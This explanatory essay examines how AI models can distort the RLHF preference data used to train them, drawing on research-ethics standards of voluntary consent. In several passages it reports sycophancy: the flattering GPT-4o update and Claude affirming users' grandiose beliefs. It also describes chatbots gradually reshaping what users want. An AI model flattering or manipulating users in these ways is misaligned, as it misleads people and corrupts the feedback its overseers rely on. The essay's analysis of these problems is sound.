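# When AI Influence on Users Invalidates the Preference Data Used to Align AI

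## What is preference data, and how can a model affect the people who supply it?

Preference data are records of which AI outputs people chose, rated or approved. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these records to adjust how their models answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer uses past choices to predict which outputs people will prefer, then trains the model to produce them.

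Developers rely on people's choices because nobody knows how to write down what makes an answer good. A program can test whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for the tone of a condolence letter. Most people can still tell which of two letters is better, even if they couldn't have written either. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this difference between judging and writing as a core reason RLHF works.

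RLHF treats a person's choice as information about what that person wants. This is harder to assume when the person has spent the past hour or year talking to the model whose answers they are judging. An influenced preference is a reported preference that would have been different without the AI's influence.

### From a comparison to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage it continues a prompt in whatever way that writing makes likely, even if the result is harmful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the correction that follows into four steps. First, annotators, whom a developer or its contractor pays to judge outputs, rank several answers to the same prompt. Second, if several annotators have judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the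 developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Fourth, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings. Under either approach, anything that influences the annotators' rankings also affects the language model.

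Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert sets out in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) shows that the probability depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). If p is the probability that a judge prefers A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). For each recorded comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

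Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 70 choose A. The loss is smallest when the formula also gives A a probability of 0.7, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Then suppose ten of those people switch from B to A because of something the model did beforehand, such as a line of praise or a confident aside. A's share rises to 80% and the gap to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, although neither answer has changed. The extra 0.54 cannot be distinguished from the rest of the gap in the data, and because only gaps matter, there is no absolute scale of quality on which the change would look odd.

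Developers then use the scores to train the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, with a weight that Lambert writes as β. In the simple case where training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time with the first set of labels and 80% with the second. If β is 0.5, the figures are about 84% and 94%, so with the second set of labels the model gives B only about 6% of the time, although 20 people in 100 still prefer it.

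In practice, a reward model is a neural network fitted to many comparisons on different prompts. It learns to score features that the preferred answers share, rather than keeping a separate gap for every pair of answers. If influence made people favor warm answers more in a few thousand conversations, the model can also score warm answers higher on prompts for which nobody compared answers.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, call using the Bradley-Terry model common and successful practice, but find it unclear why a model made for matching players in games should suit answers that people have compared only sparsely. Lambert calls it a useful approximation. The choice of formula matters little for influence, because any rule that gives a higher score to the answer more people choose will pass the shift from 70% to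 80% on to the AI model.

The ten people may also have switched for a good reason, such as the model pointing out a factual error in answer B. Their preferences would still be influenced in the sense defined above, and the arithmetic would be the same. So knowing that a preference was influenced isn't enough to tell whether the label is fit to use.

### Annotators, users and behaviour

Paid annotators supply the most deliberate kind of preference data. They follow written instructions and often mark their choice on a graded scale, such as from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers usually reduce to one chosen and one rejected answer. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. He also describes collecting this data as one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. As of 2026,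 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

The companies with the leading closed models disclose a little. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, assess whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals who represent real office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" for its Gemini 3 Pro family.

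Users give feedback while using a model for something else, by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its model GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering. According to Anthropic's summary, the company may train on chats that users report through the thumbs buttons or otherwise agree to share, and on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. When a user sends feedback, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats as context when a user who has switched off activity-saving sends feedback.

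Meta has published the fullest account of training on such clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from heart-shaped "Love" reactions in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so the team assembled a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model, giving predicted hearts no weight, moderate weight or high weight. In a live test, the moderate-weight version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight, and the high-weight version drew 28% more. When the researchers read the outputs, the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Because the versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, the change in tone came from training on users' clicks.

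Behavioural signals don't require the user to judge anything. Han and colleagues list several that a developer could use: whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. They chose to train on hearts, an explicit reaction, partly because hearts predicted return visits. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

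Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on user behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' responses to the company's coding model, converting them into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The reported results include how often the model's edits survive in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied reply. For its code-completion model, Cursor reported a cycle of two hours or less, and a new version whose suggestions users accepted 28% more often. An edit's survival is decent evidence that it was useful. Continued chatting is weaker evidence, because people also keep chatting out of habit or because they haven't yet got the help they need. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in trials before a release, where they can affect which model reaches the public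 without entering any training set.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google summaries above omit the number of people who supplied judgements and the weight that each kind of judgement carried. The companies published them because the European Union's AI Act obliges developers to summarise their training content publicly. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded most of the summaries it found at about a C for transparency.

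### Where rules and AI judges have replaced people

Human labels are no longer the only way to steer a model's training. When a question has a correct answer, a program can build the preference pair automatically. In mathematics, for example, it marks a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. For qualities that have no single correct answer, developers describe the behaviour they want in a document, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and use AI models to generate training data from it. Teams that cannot afford human data often use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has already trained.

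*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, states that training now often includes data generated from such documents but that human feedback still plays a central role. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec as a reward signal alongside correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In its April 2025 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company says it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach models how to apply its principles. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

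Automatic checks are most developed for tasks with known correct answers. Human judgement therefore matters more for tone, personal advice and taste, where people's opinions are probably also easier to influence. Using an AI judge does not remove this problem if the judge was trained on earlier human choices, because its judgements will reflect whatever influence shaped those choices.

### Four routes of influence

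The model being trained often writes the answers that people compare. Lambert explains that developers prefer this because models write differently, and a model learns more from comparisons of its own outputs or those of a closely related model. The chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be bad. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler and gets two drafts that both threaten legal action. She picks the more polite one. She still wants the same thing from her landlord, but her choice is recorded as a preference for polite threats, with no sign that she would have liked a friendly reminder best. This effect can build up in a longer conversation, which normally continues from the chosen answer.

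Persuasion and flattery within a conversation can affect the user's judgement rather than the options they choose between. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to leave his job and open a café. The model calls the plan brave, then produces a financial forecast, and he gives the forecast a thumbs-up. His rating may reflect the forecast or the compliment. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Lambert mentions one proposed defence, which is to have someone other than the prompt's author label the answers, since a stranger has no stake in the café. The drawback is that a live conversation cannot continue unless the user is allowed to choose between answers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found the assistant confirming users' grandiose beliefs about themselves and pronouncing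 absent third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic", though they rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Long use of an assistant can change what a person wants. Imagine a woman who begins asking an assistant for help with difficult messages to her sister. At first she rewrites every draft. A year later she sends the drafts unchanged and is irritated when the assistant asks what she would like to say. If she has to choose between an answer that gives her a finished text and one that asks a question first, she will choose the finished text. Her label accurately reports her present preference, unlike in the tenant's case. Sharma and colleagues did find people requesting word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sending them unaltered. But they examined single conversations, so they could not track changes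 in what anyone wanted over months. People's preferences also change without AI. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists drift during and after labelling among the reasons why a single fixed score fits people badly. This ordinary drift makes it hard to isolate the AI's share of the change.

An AI suggestion can also reach annotators before they have formed a view. Suppose a paid annotator opens a comparison and the labelling tool has already highlighted answer B as "likely more accurate". She has forty more comparisons to finish before lunch, so she may agree without checking, and her label will be the same as if she had checked and agreed. The suggestion may be good, and may catch an error that a tired person would miss. But if it comes from the model in training or a closely related one, the developer has recorded the model's assessment of its own output as human judgement.

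People's exposure to these routes of influence depends on the kind of data they supply. Annotators who judge strangers' conversations have little reason to feel flattered, but they see only the options and hints that their tool displays. Users experience the persuasion directly, and habits formed over years may affect their feedback. The two groups can overlap, since annotators may also use chatbots.

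This kind of influence can make a preference unfit to train on in three ways: the person may not have permitted the use of their data, the data may not measure what developers think they measure, or the preference may not be a legitimate basis for directing a model's behaviour. A label can fail in one of these ways but not another. Research ethics has long dealt with the similar problem of how to tell whether a person's agreement is really their own, and its standards for voluntary consent offer a place to start.

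## When is a choice voluntary in research ethics?

Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise wrong you. A researcher may draw a volunteer's blood because she agreed to it, and doing so without her agreement would violate her rights. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, calls consent valid when it waives such a right. If the volunteer's consent is invalid, the researcher wrongs her even though she said yes.

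### The elements of valid consent

Ethicists usually consider consent valid when the person has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, and chooses voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the phrase "informed consent" as shorthand for all four conditions, although it mentions only information.

The modern emphasis on voluntariness goes back to 1947, when a tribunal in Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its judgment set out the principles now known as the Nuremberg Code, which begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The Code requires that people be able to choose without force, fraud, deceit, duress or other forms of constraint. O'Neil cites the testimony of Mrs M, an Auschwitz survivor who agreed to Josef Mengele's experiments after being whipped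 and warned that more whipping would follow if she disobeyed, an agreement nobody considers valid.

In a less brutal case, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained, and later argued that the injections had posed no serious risk. In O'Neil's view, the doctors had still infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies, so consent protects that right as well as people's safety.

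Scandals like this one led a US national commission to publish the Belmont Report in 1979. One of its basic principles is respect for persons. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (2025) traces this principle to two requirements, acknowledging people's autonomy and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* lists the Belmont Report's three components of consent as information, comprehension and voluntariness. Capacity also matters because someone may have clear information and be under no pressure, yet be unable to reach a decision that reflects their values, as can happen with advanced dementia.

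Most bioethicists still start from the theory of consent in Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In their theory, valid consent is an autonomous authorization, and an action is autonomous if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. Walker explains in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* that in the closely related account of Beauchamp and James Childress, a person either acts intentionally or doesn't, but understanding and control come in degrees. Nobody understands everything or escapes all influence, so an action only has to be substantially autonomous.

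The theory concerns the state of the person choosing rather than the steps the researcher followed. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* gives the example of a physician about to undergo a procedure she already knows well. She can give informed consent even if nobody tells her anything.

### A four-condition test

US federal rules on research mention coercion and undue influence without defining either. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, tried to supply a definition by drawing on legal rules on when pressure invalidates a will, a contract or a confession. They concluded that a decision is involuntary only if an influence on it is external, intentional, illegitimate and causally linked to the choice.

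An influence is external if it comes from outside the person. Confusion, fear and unreasonable hope can lead to a foolish decision, but on this view they don't make it involuntary. The authors cite a US Supreme Court case, *Colorado v. Connelly*, in which a man who had confessed to murder argued that hallucinatory voices had coerced him. The Court upheld the confession because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him.

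An influence is intentional if somebody exerts it in order to affect the choice. (Faden and Beauchamp's first condition is instead about the intentions of the person choosing.) Poverty or the lack of another treatment may leave a patient with few options, but with some possible exceptions neither makes her choice involuntary. The authors take this view partly because, if circumstances alone could invalidate consent, no poor person could ever agree to take part in research, nor could anyone who worked at an academic medical centre. They add that hardship can make deliberate pressure easier to apply and harder to detect. Intentionality is the hardest condition to apply to AI, since people disagree about whether a language model can intend anything.

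An influence is illegitimate if the person exerting it has no right to act that way under generally accepted moral norms. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave him unless he enters a study that treats his drinking, because spouses are free to end a marriage and have a lot of latitude in influencing each other. His doctor may not threaten to stop treating him unless he joins her research project, because she has taken on a duty to serve his interests. The doctor's threat is illegitimate even if it would be no more effective than the wife's.

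Finally, the influence must have caused the choice. If the doctor threatens a patient who had already decided to join, she has behaved badly, but his decision is still voluntary. The same counterfactual defines an influenced preference, which can therefore still be voluntary if the influence was unintentional or legitimate.

Courts presume that a choice is voluntary, and Appelbaum and colleagues would overturn that presumption only when a case clearly meets all four conditions. They set a high threshold because they are asking only whether a decision is voluntary, and a voluntary decision may still be uninformed or unwise.

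### Values, offers, pressure and threats

Appelbaum and colleagues classify influences in medical research using four means of influence described by the sociologist Talcott Parsons: appeals to shared values, inducement, persuasion and force. An honest appeal to values, such as asking a patient to help others with the same disease, is probably legitimate.

Inducement usually takes the form of an offer. One interviewee, a 38-year-old man with no settled home who had been unemployed for five years, had joined a study of treatment for cocaine abuse. Several weeks in hospital and a payment of $1,100 attracted him. Offers are normally legitimate because they add an option and take nothing away. Most commentators think an offer becomes undue influence if it leads someone to ignore or undervalue the risks, but they don't agree on where that point lies. It is hard to identify even afterwards, because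 people have mixed motives. A 42-year-old man in a study of opiate treatment said his $500 payment was the most important factor in his decision, and it helped him put up with side effects that included rashes. But he also wanted the free treatment and trusted the clinic's reputation.

Persuasion, in Parsons's sense, includes both accurate appeals to a person's interests and pressure, which the authors define as psychological influence applied over time within a relationship. They think pressure is probably the most common threat to voluntariness in research. It works best when the person under pressure depends on the person applying it. One man told them that his boss had suggested he join a study for his substance abuse. He rated the pressure as moderately unfair, attributed half of his motivation to pleasing his boss, and was extremely pleased to be in the study. A woman in another study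 cried as she described her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor pressing her not to enrol. She had enrolled anyway, so the pressure did not meet the causal condition.

Force includes threats and enrolling people without asking them, for example by hiding a drug in their food. Threats from researchers are generally illegitimate, but threats from relatives are harder to judge. One family told a man that he couldn't live at home unless he joined a study offering free addiction treatment, and the researchers let him enrol. The authors consider it clearly unacceptable to withhold a patient's disability cheque until she agrees to join a study.

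People can also feel pressure that nobody has applied. A patient may think his doctor will be angry if he refuses, when the doctor doesn't mind either way. The law may still count his choice as voluntary, but Appelbaum and colleagues regard it as ethically problematic because it rests on a mistake. They suggest that researchers look for such mistakes and correct them before asking for consent.

### Influence that nobody intended

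Accounts of voluntariness disagree most about unintended influence. Suppose a patient is fond of a nurse who brightens whenever anyone asks about a clinical trial. She isn't recruiting and doesn't know she does this. The patient signs up to please her, and would otherwise have declined. His choice is voluntary under the four-condition test because the nurse wasn't trying to affect it.

Faden and Beauchamp would probably agree that the nurse hasn't controlled the patient, though for a different reason. They divide influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them in control, coercion takes control away, and manipulation falls in between, with varying degrees of control. They define psychological manipulation as intentionally influencing someone by changing mental processes other than understanding. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Bloche reads their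 model as requiring someone who intends to undermine another person's autonomy. But the patient's consent could still fail their separate test of understanding. If he took the nurse's smile as a sign that the trial would suit him medically, he has misunderstood something important.

Their account is stricter than the four-condition test about deliberate influence. As O'Neil describes it, voluntariness depends on how much pressure someone else's control puts on the decision, whether through a threat or a very attractive offer. *The concept of voluntary consent* (Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2011), a later version of the account, allows that a constraining situation may also undermine voluntariness, depending on the circumstances and the person's psychological capacities.

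Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, thinks it is inconsistent to insist on intent, because defenders of the standard theory accept that a psychiatric illness can control someone's decision, and an illness has no intentions. He asks instead whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning and left them with a desire that they don't endorse or that doesn't fit the rest of their character. The nurse's smile might do this as effectively as a deliberate trick. Pugh compares the person to a ship's captain, who loses control whether the wheel is spinning loose or a usurper has seized it, although the usurper also wrongs her by putting his will in place of hers.

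*Informed Consent and the Capacity for Voluntarism* (Roberts, 2002) takes an even broader view. Roberts defines voluntarism, her term for voluntariness, as the ability to act on one's authentic sense of what is good, right and best, given one's situation, values and history. She groups the influences on it into four domains: a person's development, illness, psychology and culture, and external pressures. Many of these influences are not intended by anyone. Studies have found, for instance, that relieving severe pain radically changes patients' choices, including those about end-of-life care. Influence can also help, as when a supportive relative makes it easier for patients to work out what they want. For Roberts, then, whether the patient's choice to join the trial is voluntary would depend on whether joining fits his values. If he had long wanted to contribute to research and the nurse's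 warmth gave him the confidence to do it, his choice may be more his own than a refusal would have been.

Appelbaum and colleagues object that this assumes an authentic choice exists apart from everything that influences a person at a given time, and that no research team could apply such a standard. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues also reject authenticity as a requirement. The practical objection is strong, because researchers can't investigate each participant's life history. Still, the worry behind Roberts's view is hard to dismiss. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes someone who agrees to surgery because of a view she absorbed from novels, films, school and her parents. Her preferences are genuine and there is nothing wrong with their content, yet her consent may seem less than fully effective. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating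 in research* gives a more concrete example. People with a heroin addiction may come to believe, because of their circumstances, that they could never abstain. That belief may be false, and it could undermine the voluntariness of their consent to a heroin study even if they can resist the drug.

### Whether voluntariness depends on right and wrong

Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues say that their account is value-neutral, meaning that someone could in principle apply it without first deciding whether the influencer behaved wrongly. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 2012 that no value-neutral account can work, and O'Neil shows why by trying several definitions of excessive pressure.

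An offer is not excessive merely because it persuades someone to take part. People accept money for dangerous jobs all the time, and nobody calls their consent involuntary. It also seems wrong to call pressure excessive whenever it leaves a person no reasonable alternative, because that would cover a financially secure volunteer whose payment is so generous that refusing would be silly. Requiring that the alternatives be unacceptable, as they might be for a homeless person offered cash, is still not enough, because a cancer patient who agrees to chemotherapy also has no acceptable alternative, and her consent is valid.

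A moral account can separate these cases by treating consent as involuntary if the person gave it because someone wrongly removed or withheld an option they would have preferred. Mrs M had a right to refuse the experiments without being whipped, whereas the homeless volunteer has lost nothing that the researcher owed him. Suppose a researcher promises a volunteer $100 for each of four stages but, when the volunteer wants to stop after two, tells him he will get $400 for finishing or nothing at all. If the volunteer continues only because he can no longer leave with the $200 he was promised, his consent is involuntary. Khalid and Brendel (2024), in *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, describe a similar account for mental health care, built on Wertheimer's work, which defines coercion as a threat to make patients worse off than some moral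 baseline. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, extends the moral approach to nudges, which steer people through the way a choice is presented. He argues that a nudge undermines voluntary consent if and only if it can't be justified to the patient.

Wertheimer and Appelbaum's group disagree less than they seem to, since the group's condition of illegitimacy already requires a moral judgement. They differ more sharply over pressure from people outside the study. If prison staff, acting on their own, threaten inmates who refuse to join a study, the inmates' choices meet all four of the group's conditions for being involuntary. On the version of the moral account that Wertheimer developed with Franklin Miller, the inmates' consent to the researcher remains voluntary unless the researcher also wronged them, for example by failing in a duty to protect them from the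 threats.

The patient who liked the nurse probably made a voluntary choice on any of these moral accounts, because the nurse took away no option he was entitled to. But people can wrong each other without meaning to. O'Neil imagines a researcher who sincerely tells a cancer patient that an experimental drug has a small chance of helping him, but who should have known that the trial's dose is too low to work. The philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum hold that her mistake doesn't invalidate his consent, because she wasn't knowingly controlling his decision. Miller and Wertheimer's approach implies that it does, because she failed to give him accurate information she owed him. In O'Neil's terms, the consent is defective because the patient was misinformed, not because it was involuntary, but the case still shows that negligence can be enough to invalidate consent.

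### When patients take research for treatment

Patients often misunderstand clinical trials even when researchers have explained them carefully. A trial exists to produce knowledge, so it may assign treatments at random, give some participants a placebo, or include painful procedures that don't benefit them medically. The therapeutic misconception is the belief that research works like ordinary care, where a doctor chooses a treatment for each patient. Patients may assume that a doctor picked their treatment for them, that nobody would give them a placebo, or that any burdensome procedure must be for their own good. O'Neil describes these beliefs as highly resistant to disclosure.

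Under the four-condition test, a patient with this misconception can consent voluntarily, because unreasonable hope is an internal influence. But Roberts counts misplaced hope among the influences that can distort the values behind a choice. Faden and Beauchamp's theory is the strictest, because it requires people to understand everything material to their decision. A patient who misunderstands a material fact therefore hasn't validly consented, however good the explanation was. O'Neil finds this alarming because the misconception is so common that it would mean researchers have been violating participants' rights on a large scale for years.

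One alternative is to require only a minimal understanding of what the researcher will do, but this seems too lenient. Suppose a researcher hides the fact that a patient could get the treatment she needs outside the trial. She might fully understand the painful biopsies she agreed to, but the researcher has still wronged her. Bromwich and Millum make the validity of consent depend partly on the researcher's conduct. They compare two studies of a drug with an undisclosed side effect. In one, no expert knows about the side effect yet. In the other, the researcher knows about it but doesn't tell the volunteers. Both groups have the same false belief about the drug, but only the second group's consent seems invalid. On this view, a misconception that remains after an honest and thorough explanation need not invalidate consent. That is more plausible than blaming a careful researcher for every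 mistake a patient makes, but it doesn't ensure that the patient understood what she was agreeing to.

### Attempts to measure voluntariness

Appelbaum and colleagues reviewed the field in 2009 and found few studies of voluntariness in research, no two of which had used the same methods. In a Ugandan malaria study, 6% of respondents reported pressure from the research team and 5% from other doctors or nurses, but none believed they couldn't refuse. A comparable study in Thailand found no reports of pressure from research staff. In another study, one of thirty prisoners said someone had threatened or forced him to take part, and all thirty felt the final decision had been their own.

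By then the same three authors had interviewed 88 clinical trial participants at a US medical centre, including the man in the cocaine study. They published the full results separately in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Preliminary Empirical Investigation*. Thirty-one (35%) reported an offer, three reported pressure and none reported a threat. Nineteen of the 31 gave the offer the lowest possible score for its importance to their decision.

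Participants also completed the Perceived Coercion Scale, five true-or-false questions first developed for patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals. Of the 86 people with scores, 65 gave no answer that suggested coercion. Most of the answers that did came from one item, "It was my idea to sign up for the research project", which a patient might mark false because a doctor had mentioned the trial first. On a separate scale from one to ten, 73 of 85 people rated their decision completely voluntary. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues have proposed another questionnaire, the Decision Making Control Instrument, to measure how much control people feel they had.

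Other studies are less reassuring. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* found that people considering a genetic study clearly understood that joining was voluntary, yet many felt some pressure to join, and half felt a social duty to. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (2023), a review of twenty years of research, found little evidence that patients often faced direct threats, but it found undue influence from doctors, relatives and financial incentives. For example, some investigators overstated a treatment's benefits or understated its side effects.

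These results are consistent if overt threats are rare and milder pressure is more common, but the evidence is too thin to say how common. The study of 88 people took place at a single institution and excluded anyone who declined to be contacted. More seriously, a questionnaire can record only the influences that people notice and are willing to report. A review summarised in *Questioning the Voluntary Nature of Informed Consent* (Lim, 2002) points out that trust in a physician can affect patients consciously or unconsciously. In another study, researchers asked members of a jury pool to imagine being offered $500 to join a drug trial. Most thought the money would influence other people but not themselves.

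Experiments can avoid this problem by varying the influence and comparing what people do. In 2009 Appelbaum and colleagues knew of only one set of experiments that had done so with real choices. The investigators paid people with substance abuse problems between $10 and $160 to attend follow-up appointments. Higher payments improved attendance, with no sign of undue influence, but everyone in the experiments had already agreed to take part.

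## Why should a training label meet a standard made for consent?

The standards of voluntary consent apply to people deciding whether to let someone do something to them. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares consenting to magic, because people change one another's rights and obligations merely by deciding to. An annotator who marks answer A as better than answer B is only making a judgement, which may be careless or mistaken but doesn't release anybody from a duty.

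The case for comparing labels with consent rests on why threats invalidate consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) explains that threats give one person illegitimate control over how another deliberates. If a developer makes a model behave in some way because people chose that behavior, control over those people's deliberation could undermine the developer's reason too. The comparison is still open to doubt, because a label might only measure what someone likes, and a measurement doesn't have to be voluntary.

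### Permission, measurement and standing

Suppose a father uses a chatbot to write bedtime stories for his daughter. It offers him two, he taps the shorter one, and the company trains its model on his choice.

The company may have used his tap without permission, perhaps after he switched off the setting that lets it train on his chats. If so, it has wronged him, even though the tap correctly shows which story he wanted and his taste is a sensible guide to the stories he should get.

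The tap may not measure his preference. Perhaps he left the setting on, but his daughter bumped his arm as he reached for the longer story. The company has his permission, but the tap doesn't record his taste, which would have been a good guide.

Or his preference may lack the standing to direct the model. Perhaps he gave permission and chose carefully, but the story he likes copies a living author's book almost word for word. The company has measured a real preference, but that preference doesn't settle whether the model should copy books, because the author has a claim too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical case in which most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers may show what would please users, but not what is best once legal and moral considerations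 are included. Consent has a similar limit. *Forms and conditions* (Simmons, 1998) notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime.

AI influence can also take away a preference's standing as a reason for training. Suppose the father used to enjoy making up stories, but the chatbot has spent a year hinting that his stories are dull. He now sincerely prefers getting a finished story over getting help inventing one. His tap accurately records that preference, and the company has permission to use it. But if the company cites the preference to justify training the model to take over the storytelling, it is relying on a preference that its own product created.

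Influence can also affect permission and measurement. If the chatbot had nagged the father into switching on the training setting, the standards of voluntary consent would apply directly, without an analogy. Influence matters to measurement only if it makes the label a less accurate report of what the developer wants to know.

### How measurement and permission fail in practice

Preference measurement can fail even when no AI has persuaded the rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One person scored the same chatbot greeting, given in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the person probably had no preference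 to report. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" was balanced or evasive. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common the problem is across the dataset.

Consistency doesn't guarantee good measurement either. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own ratings if asked again, but they are measuring different things.

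*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that people who agree to let their data be used for AI training can't foresee what a model will produce from it. They also can't fully withdraw their consent, because removing the data's influence would mean retraining the model, and even that might leave traces.

Pistilli and Trevelin call their third problem the autonomy trap. By consenting, a person can help build systems that later reduce their control over their own life. Pistilli and Trevelin give three examples. Shared social media data may help a platform decide what a person sees and how it presents them to others. A shared financial history may enable a lender to classify someone as a bad risk. Shared recordings may enable a model to imitate a person's voice saying things they would never say.

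The social media case is the closest to preference data. The father's taps could teach a model that parents like finished stories, and the model could then give him fewer chances to invent his own. This doesn't by itself make his consent invalid, since people validly agree to limit their later choices when they sign a lease, but a lease states its limits in advance and comes to an end. Individual consent also can't solve the collective part of the problem, because if the father refuses, thousands of other parents will still train the model he uses.

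### What annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three jobs annotators might do. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise some authority over how the model behaves. He doesn't discuss AI influence on annotators, so what follows about its effects is an inference from his account.

Under the extension model, an annotator should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and in choosing annotators they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. Influence damages such a label only if it moves the annotator away from what the designers think. If an AI suggestion reminds her of a forgotten company rule on tone, the label improves. Whether she accepted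 the suggestion freely makes no difference to the label, though pressuring her might still wrong her as an employee.

Under the evidence model, designers should take annotators' judgements seriously because the annotators may know something the designers don't. If annotators are judging a safe dose of medicine, for example, influence does damage when it makes them less accurate, but a good argument from an AI model may make them more accurate. Influence can also reduce the amount of evidence. If five annotators judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five copy one suggestion that has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although the developer still sees five people agreeing. A suggestion that was right 90% of the time would be more accurate than the independent majority,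 but the five matching labels would provide no evidence beyond the suggestion itself.

Annotators can also provide evidence about public opinion, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. AI influence damages this evidence if it makes the annotators' views differ from the public's. If chatbots have changed everyone's views in the same way, the annotators will still report public opinion correctly, and any remaining objection would be about whether that opinion should count.

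The authority model comes closest to consent. Under it, annotators' choices give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". He thinks a lone annotator has no such authority, but that a random or representative group could acquire it if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. The group must also be independent, and designers undermine its independence when they select annotators who agree with them, coach annotators with worked examples or overrule their decisions.

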